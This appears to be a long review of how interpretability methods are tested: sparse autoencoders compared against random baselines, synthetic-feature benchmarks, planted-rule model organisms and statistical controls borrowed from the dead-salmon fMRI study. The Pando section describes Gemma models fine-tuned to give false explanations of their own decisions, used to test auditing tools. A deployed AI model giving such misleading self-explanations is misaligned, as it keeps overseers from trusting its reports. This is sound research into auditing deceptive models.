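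In an online discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several people similarly argued that random models still produce single-token features, which are the easiest to describe and predict. They also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023, on a one-layer model. Many of its features responded to single tokens such as "span" and "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense. One participant offered to bet that the features of random networks are much worse than those of real language models, whatever the scores.

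Heap and colleagues acknowledge two earlier results that did find a difference between trained and random models. In the one-layer experiment, automated scores separated the trained model from the random one, which fits their own finding that the gap is wider in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure about chess games from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are rare and their rarity corresponds to meaning. A word like "serendipitous" seldom occurs, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare. If this is right, much of the structure in a random model's features comes from the text.

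### Known features that autoencoders miss

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct numbers of total and active features.

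They measured reconstruction with explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. To measure recovery, they looked for the autoencoder direction closest to each true feature.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Two autoencoders with the same reconstruction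 score could therefore differ about fivefold in how many true features they found.

The ambiguity in the two-neuron example suggests how this can happen. When thousands of directions share a small space, many different combinations of them produce nearly the same activations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, but it might not be, because their artificial space is very crowded. By a rough calculation, each of their features has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35.

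In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour averages only about 0.15. Their data are also more realistic because some features tend to occur together and some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". They trained autoencoders with 4,096 features and tested whether each learned feature was active when its closest true feature was. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed activity and false alarms, peaked at about 0.88 for the best design. Simple classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.974.

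Reconstruction quality was a poor predictor of recovery here too. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best despite reconstructing the activations poorly. A design called Matching Pursuit, which picks its active features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. As the researchers crowded the features closer together, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

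It is less clear which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, and TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used different settings and a different measure of recovery, and they didn't test TopK.

The imperfect recovery isn't inevitable either. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's model Claude worked on the benchmark overnight and raised the best F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human input, the score reached 0.97, about the same as the classifiers'. The researcher who ran the project suspected that many of the gains were specific to this artificial dataset and planned to test the new design on varied versions of it.

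### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model, but here the language model was fully trained and the researchers randomized part of the autoencoder. They made three restricted versions, each with 73,728 features:

- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions were random and stayed fixed, while the encoder learned when to activate them.
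- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8.
- With a frozen encoder, the patterns in the activations to which each feature responded were random. The autoencoder could learn only the threshold for activity and the directions.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. In sparse probing, they find the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as a positive review, and measure how accurately a simple classifier detects the concept from that feature alone. Causal editing tests whether changing features changes only the intended fact. For example, they copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

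These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features per token:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper measured interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini describe 200 features from each autoencoder and then take a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature. Its summary reports scores of 0.87 for the restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for the trained ones.

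The paper's conclusion that its random baselines match trained autoencoders is somewhat too strong. Its summary gives baseline scores of 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 on both for trained autoencoders, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline came that close on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the rest.

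The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a great deal, despite its name. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have essentially no chance of lining up exactly with a given concept. But they can line up partly. If $v$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a concept at right angles to it, the decoder can learn the direction $0.8v + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

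The researchers also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a concept. Sparse probing then scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. These results are better evidence for their argument, because the scores fell only modestly even though the directions could change much less during training.

The interpretability result needs a similar qualification. The score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained in two of the three restricted versions. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values, the scores dropped, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

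Even the frozen encoder produced some features that looked meaningful. Examples from the restricted autoencoders include "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" and expressions about future events and deadlines. The researchers chose these from the best-scoring features, much as topic-model papers used to print their best word lists. Among tens of thousands of random features computed from a trained language model's activations, a few will track almost any concept by chance. A handful of good examples therefore can't show that an autoencoder has learned to separate concepts.

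### What a similar score leaves open

Trained autoencoders may still find something real. Suppose that 95% of autoencoders with learned features would pass some test, and so would 90% of those without them. Someone who began with even odds and then saw a pass should raise the probability of learned features only to $95/(95+90)$, or about 51%. The pass is very weak evidence for learned features, but it doesn't count against them. A failure would be more informative, lowering the probability to $5/(5+10)$, or about 33%.

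Both groups accept this limit. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each measure separately. A large gap would be evidence of learning, but it wouldn't show that any particular description was right.

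Some methods do clearly separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's activations, without an autoencoder. On three trained models, its average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions. In two of the random models, none of the 175 features it looked for reached the paper's threshold, while 11 did in the third.

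### Do the same features come back?

Researchers can also test features without using descriptions, by retraining the autoencoder from a different random start and checking whether the same features reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For each feature in one reference autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature's stability is the fraction that did, so a feature that reappeared in 76 of them would have a stability of $76/95 = 0.8$.

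About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer features were that stable, even though features from the random model could still get high detection scores. One possible reason single-token features didn't reappear is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the autoencoders had only 16,384 features, so different runs could have picked out different tokens.

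Removing stable features also damaged the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, so unstable features tracked spelling rather than meaning more often than stable ones did.

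An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise, however. The unstable directions differed between runs but occupied much the same region of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane but usually divided it differently each time. In such a case, a description of one feature may be accurate for that autoencoder, but another run would produce a different, equally good set of features.

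Stability also depends on an autoencoder's size and design, so autoencoders can't be ranked by stability alone. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched between runs for an autoencoder with only 15 features, and cites an earlier figure of about 30% for large ones. A small autoencoder could be highly stable because it records only the broadest distinctions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the traditional autoencoder, which penalizes activity, had 81% stable features at one setting but explained less of the variance than TopK did.

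### Testing the scores themselves

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for autoencoders. The automated interpretability score was fairly repeatable. It averaged 0.839 over five runs on the same autoencoder, and two single runs would need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. But it couldn't reliably distinguish four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times. Only 7 of the 34 measures could, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other measures was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

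Two measures that involve removing features and checking whether the right information disappears had worse problems. At some settings, both scores fell as training went on, even though training should improve an autoencoder. Chanin also tested both measures on artificial data with known features, and one gave a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't test the automated interpretability score this way because the artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

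## Models with planted rules: checking explanations against a known answer

Researchers can train a real language model to follow a rule they choose, such as "buy the car if it is used". They then know the right answer (the ground truth) in advance, and unlike Chanin's artificial features, it has a meaning they can put in ordinary words. They call a model with a deliberately trained trait a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

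When a model has a planted rule, evaluators can check an explanation against that rule instead of judging whether it looks sensible. If the rule is to buy every used car and no others, an explanation that gives price as a reason is wrong, even though most buyers care about price.

### Benchmarks with partly known answers

Some earlier benchmarks rely on facts that researchers can check. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact inside a model without changing others, as in the causal editing test with Tokyo and Paris. *CausalGym* (2024) uses linguistic tasks and measures how much a model's behaviour changes when researchers alter the activity a method picks out. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores methods on finding the components that carry out a task and the place where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the carried 1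 in an addition. It found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons for locating stored values. Entrants in a later competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), improved on both tasks, for instance by combining several methods for finding components.

In most of these tests, researchers know what the output should become after a change, but not how the model works inside. MIB includes one exception, a model trained to use a known circuit to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Mueller and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Edge activation patching, which swaps the value on one connection at a time and records the exact effect, scored only 0.28. On GPT-2,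 where nobody knows the true circuit, the same method had scored slightly higher than all the others on faithfulness, so a researcher who had seen only that result would have had no reason to doubt the method. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they suspect this explains the score of 0.28.

### Could someone have just asked the model?

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem with how researchers test such tools. Suppose an auditor uses one to examine the internals of a lending model and discovers that it rejects everyone under 25. The auditor might have learned the same thing by asking the model for its reasons. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, including any explanations it writes, while white-box access also includes the internals. Researchers can't tell whether a white-box tool contributed anything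 unless someone attempts the same task with black-box access.

Both sides also need the same amount of evidence. One of the researchers complains in a blog post, *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, that an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, let its black-box method question the model extensively but gave users of sparse autoencoders results from only 50 fixed prompts.

Zhong and colleagues controlled both the evidence and the explanations. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to answer yes or no according to its own randomly generated decision tree. The models decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation violated a policy. Every case had ten named fields, and each tree checked one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give truthful explanations with their answers, a third learned to give false explanations that cited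 fields outside the tree, and a third learned only to answer. Zhong and colleagues kept only the models that followed their trees on more than 95% of new cases.

### From a rule to a score

In the car scenario, the fields are brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. One model learned a rule that used only fuel economy. It trained on 100,000 car descriptions, phrased in about 1,000 ways and each followed by a yes or a no.

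To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues show GPT-5.1 ten cars with the model's answers, along with the tool's output, and ask it to work out the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cars. The score is the share of the model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

The fuel-economy model rejected six of the ten cars, which got 35 to 59 miles per gallon, and accepted the other four, which got 25 to 30. The tool's importance scores averaged 20.7 for fuel economy and 9.8 for horsepower, the next highest. GPT-5.1 proposed that the model accepts cars that get at most 32 miles per gallon, and this rule predicted 97% of the other decisions. None of the ten cars got between 30 and 35, so GPT-5.1 had to guess the exact cutoff, which probably explains the remaining errors.

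This example comes from an improved version of the test that also supplied some simple candidate rules and the model's own attempts to explain itself. The model had never learned to give explanations, and its attempts relied heavily on the tool. When one field's importance score was far above the others, the test wrote that field into the start of the reply, so the model received "no, because the mpg" and only had to add "is 35". In another example, the rule combined colour, horsepower and drivetrain. GPT-5.1 proposed that the model accepted white cars with front-wheel drive, which left out horsepower, and got 75% right.

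### What the tools added

In the main comparison, one agent (the pair of language models) saw only the ten cases. Another also saw how the model continued after "yes, because" or "no, because". The rest saw the ten cases and the output of one white-box tool:

- Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each field.
- Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant of this with a modified backward calculation.
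- The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there.
- Sparse autoencoders list active features with short descriptions.
- Circuit tracing maps how such features influence each other on the way to the answer.

These are the average percentages of decisions predicted correctly, with 240 models in each column:

| Seen in addition to the ten cases | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
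|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they had learned to give false explanations or none, the two gradient-based methods improved on the ten cases alone by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools gave no reliable benefit. RelP's success is a little surprising, because it is related to the relevance methods that Sixt and colleagues found to ignore the later layers of image networks.

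False explanations lowered the score by only about two points, perhaps because GPT-5.1 could check them against the ten cases. They still had some influence, since agents that read them named the false rule's fields more often than expected by chance.

The gradient result is less impressive next to another of the paper's baselines, a simple program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten cases, and lets the rest vote on each new case. Without looking inside the model, it scored 76.3%, 77.1% and 78.5% in the three columns, about as good as gradients and, in the last column, almost as good as RelP. The program had an unfair advantage because it was built on the assumption that the rule was a tree. Still, its success suggests that the tools may have helped partly by making up for GPT-5.1's difficulty in working out rules from examples, and not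 only by providing information that the examples couldn't.

RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. For the trees that checked four fields, RelP raised the score for naming the right fields from 34% with no tool to 57%, but it raised the share of correct predictions only from 57% to 61%. Such a tree has 16 endpoints, and ten cases can reach at most ten of them, so an agent that knows the right fields may still have no evidence about much of the rule.

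### Describing the car or describing the decision

Zhong and colleagues think most of the tools failed because they reflect what the input contains and not what the model does with it. To test this, they took the importance scores that each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They then calculated how much of the variation depended on which field it was, and how much more depended on whether that field was in the rule:

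| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active features | 10% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features typical of the scenario | 33% | 0.2% |

One model's rule was to buy used cars. When the input described a used BMW, the strongly active autoencoder features included ones for the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. A few features concerned the car's condition, but an agent reading the list couldn't tell which fields affected the decision and which just appeared in the text. Guided Backpropagation had a similar problem, since its maps showed the bird whether or not the network had learned anything about birds.

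A list of car-related features looks very plausible for a car-buying model, and the researchers found it easy to fool themselves. According to the blog post, its author several times adjusted the set-up until a tool seemed to work on some test examples, then realized they had looked only at the favourable parts of the output or that the result wasn't statistically significant.

Zhong and colleagues also had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the method. It ran 78 experiments, many of which used autoencoder features, attention weights or other internal signals. The best resulting method predicted only one or two percentage points more of the decisions than RelP did.

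### The most a tool could add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any white-box tool can contribute. Let $D$ be the labelled cases, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

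The conditional mutual information $I$ measures, in nats, how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the cases, the explanation and the new input. For comparison, the result of a fair coin flip contains $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If the explanation already determines every answer, $I$ is zero, however accurate the tool is.

To raise accuracy by 5 percentage points, a tool must provide at least

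$$I \ge 2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

which is less than 1% of the information in a coin flip. That can be enough. Someone who can only guess at 50% and improves to 55% with a tool has gained almost exactly 0.005 nats.

A tool can also provide much more information without improving accuracy. Suppose an auditor is 75% sure that the model will say yes to each of a set of cars. The tool raises this to 90% for half of them and lowers it to 60% for the rest. This provides about 0.063 nats of information, which could raise accuracy by up to 18 points according to the formula. But "yes" is still the best guess for every car, so accuracy does not improve. Someone deciding which cars to investigate further could still use the information, but Pando's score would not reflect it.

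The limit applies to the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 is not one, since the voting program often extracted more information from the same ten cases. A tool can help an imperfect predictor just by making existing information easier to use, so RelP's gain can't be converted directly into nats. No agent in the main comparison had both an explanation and a white-box tool, so the comparison also doesn't measure the quantity in the formula, which is how much a tool would add for an auditor who had already questioned the model.

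### How much depends on the planting

All 720 models are small, with about 2 billion parameters each, and their rules are much tidier than anything a model would pick up in ordinary training. Each field also appears as a word or number in the input, which suits gradients because they assign importance to pieces of the input. An auditor looking for a hidden motive might find no word in the input that corresponds to it.

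For these reasons, the blog post gives more weight to the negative results than to the positive ones. A tool that fails on a tidy rule will probably fail on a messy one. That seems right for the tools as tested, but the researchers used autoencoders and circuit-tracing components built for Gemma before it learned the rules. An autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model might have found a feature for the decision. The researchers decided against training one, mainly because of the cost but also because they worried that the extra training data would reveal more of the model's answers.

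The test resembles forward simulation, but language models read the output instead of people, so it provides no direct evidence about human understanding. A person could hardly have read the circuit-tracing output, which the researchers had to cut to about 200,000 tokens even for GPT-5.1. The language models' limitations probably don't explain why the other tools failed, though, because those tools' importance scores barely reflected the rule.

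Gradients have also done well on a very different benchmark with known answers. *WOMBAT* (2026) tests explanations of networks that analyse molecules. Plain gradients had a mean average precision of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the baseline. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for networks of this kind, scored about 0.40.

The way researchers plant a rule may affect which tools can find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's car models that had learned only to answer, and found that the training had damaged them. Their scores for general conversation had fallen by about 14%, and a language model could tell their reasoning on maths problems from the original Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with less damage by training on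 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

They then ran nine of Pando's methods on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability, so Pando's result for it may partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. But this pattern is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten cases alone on undamaged models.

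Wang and colleagues also found that single results are unreliable. They ran the RelP agent five times on one model whose tree checked three fields. The agent proposed a different rule almost every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 models removes much of this noise, but one striking success or failure is very weak evidence about a tool.

Some of the rules were also simpler than intended. In Wang and colleagues' sample, a single field was enough to reproduce 10 of the 20 rules that were supposed to use two, although Zhong and colleagues write that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as its tree checks. If a tree checks a car's condition and then its price, but accepts every used car and rejects every new one, the price makes no difference. The comparison between tools still holds, because they were all tested on the same models.

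The black-box baseline helped Wang and colleagues avoid wrongly concluding that more capable models are easier to interpret. In Pando's original models, greater general ability correlated with better rule recovery for most of the tools. The same was true of the agent that saw only the ten cases, even though a model's general ability can't affect how easily someone works out a rule from correct answers. The common cause was simpler rules, which were easier to recover and reduced the models' general ability less during training.

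Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still uncovered the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and the ranking of the training methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model.

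They also taught the quirks to new models by training them to imitate the original models' outputs. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the original models but only 16.3% for the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several different ways. Zhong and colleagues varied the wording of the inputs and mixed in ordinary text, and gradient-based methods stayed ahead, but they trained all their models with the same basic method.

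## Explanations of untrained networks and the case for statistical tests

When researchers plant a rule, they know what a good explanation should show. They can also test a method where there is nothing to find. The best-known example is a 2009 brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The software divides a scan into small blocks called voxels and tests each one for more activity during the photographs than during rest. With a commonly used threshold, it found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

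The threshold was a p-value of 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed when there is no real effect. If someone runs 100 tests on pure noise and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ results will look real. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/100 = 0.0005$, which reduces the expected number of false findings from 5 to 0.05.

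A typical brain scan has 130,000 voxels, so even a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 130 false findings. Bennett and colleagues think the Bonferroni correction is too strict for scans, because neighbouring voxels tend to have similar values, so they used two less strict corrections. Neither left any active voxels in the salmon. In 2008, about a quarter of the relevant studies in one leading brain-imaging journal had reported no correction.

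### Sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised) repeats the exercise with a neural network. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then found the main directions in which these averages varied and tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers left out the correction on purpose and expect it would remove these findings, as it did for the salmon.

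The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, and it detected sentiment better than chance in sentences it hadn't trained on. This second result is harder to dismiss and probably isn't a fluke. Each word keeps its own initial numbers, as in Heap and colleagues' random models, so a probe can learn that sentences containing "terrible" are usually negative, whether or not the network has learned anything about films.

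The researchers therefore propose comparing the trained network with random ones instead of with chance. They apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomized copies, and give each result a score $T$, such as the probe's accuracy. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network, and 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well. Then $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04.

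They tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The third probe used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of this model kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly, so the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

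The sentiment result leaves open whether BERT learned anything about sentiment, because this probe can't separate what BERT learned from the information already in the words. The effect grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might find a difference.

The test also has a multiple-comparisons problem. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101$, or about 0.0099. Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks. The researchers say that 20 are enough to get below 0.05, but that is true only for a single test.

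The choice of random network matters too. Besides replacing all the weights, the researchers suggest shuffling the labels, using a partly trained model, or rotating the activations at random. A rotation would be useless for testing a linear probe, because the probe could learn the rotated direction. It would be a better control for a method that reads individual neurons.

### Explanations as estimates

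Comparison with random networks is only part of the proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The researchers want to treat an explanation as an estimate, like an average calculated from a sample. Before looking for one, researchers would state which questions it should answer, what forms it may take, and how they will measure its errors. If $q$ is a question about the model and $e$ an explanation, the explanation's error is

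$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{the model's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are.

A toy model from the paper shows why the questions matter. Its input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The permitted explanations are circuits that keep some components and fix the others at 0:

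| Circuit | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole model) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits correctly predict the model's output for every input. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the one with only B, and each omits half of the mechanism. Only the correct circuit also predicts what happens when someone sets A or B to 1. The researchers knew to ask about these changes because they had built the model, but finding the right questions to ask about a large network is an unsolved problem.

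### Four ways to be wrong

The paper distinguishes four problems that people often lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the sample or the random start, or comes from running too many tests.
- **Misspecification.** No explanation of the permitted form fits the model well.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch with the claim.** Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another.

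The salmon study illustrates the last problem as well as the first. The scan compared looking at photographs with resting, so even in a live fish, the same active voxels would have shown only that the fish responded to photographs, not that it recognized emotions.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and misspecification shows up as an error that stays high. Comparison with random networks exposes many mismatched claims, such as treating information in the words as something the model computed. Non-identifiability is harder because nothing looks wrong. In the toy model, A alone has a perfect score on the ordinary questions, and more data would only confirm it. Beating a thousand random networks wouldn't help either, since B alone could beat them too. The researchers recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than only the one the method returned.

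### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

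One circuit from another of their XOR networks shows how this happens. Each neuron's activation is a continuous number, so anyone who wants to treat it as a 0 or a 1 has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of −0.003, the first neuron means "the inputs are not both 1". With a cutoff of 0.321, it means "neither input is 1". The second neuron can also have either meaning, which gives two interpretations:

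| Number of inputs equal to 1 | First interpretation: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Second interpretation: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| One | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In both interpretations, the output is 1 exactly when the two neurons differ. But the interpretations assign different meanings to each neuron, and the circuit's activations fit both equally well.

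The disagreement arises partly because Méloux and colleagues allowed descriptions with only two values. These neurons' activations seem to have three levels, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1, and a description with three values could cover both interpretations. They therefore probably overcounted the truly different explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they recorded a neuron's value on one input, inserted it while the network processed another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two algorithms on the first network, and both passed perfectly. Together, the algorithms could be placed in the network in 159 ways. The extra questions that settled the toy example were tests of this kind, so these tests help but don't guarantee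 a single answer.

The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but the average never fell to one. These networks are tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. However, they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

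Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer who only needs to predict or control the network can use any explanation that works. But someone who says "this neuron detects that neither input is 1" makes a stronger claim and needs evidence that rules out the other interpretation.

### Claims that can turn out to be false

Lee and colleagues drew on the older criticism of heat maps in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, where Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers rely too much on intuitions they never verify. Striking pictures make this worse, they argue, by giving people a feeling of understanding. They advise readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

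Their main example besides heat maps is the study of single neurons. One group had found a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. Another group later removed the neuron, and the model still detected sentiment almost as well. The neuron did respond to sentiment, but people had too easily assumed that the model depended on it.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a claim in steps. They begin with "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" is so vague. The claim that such neurons should exist is testable but weak, since they might exist without doing anything. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and reduce it more when the neurons are more selective. If the network instead represents curves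 across many neurons, removing that shared direction should reduce accuracy more than removing the individual neurons does, so the experiment can distinguish between the two explanations.

Lee and colleagues (May 2026) ask for more. A claim should be falsifiable, but it should also be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and on altered inputs, and predictive, so that it forecasts failures nobody has seen yet. They judged four families of methods by these standards:

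| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
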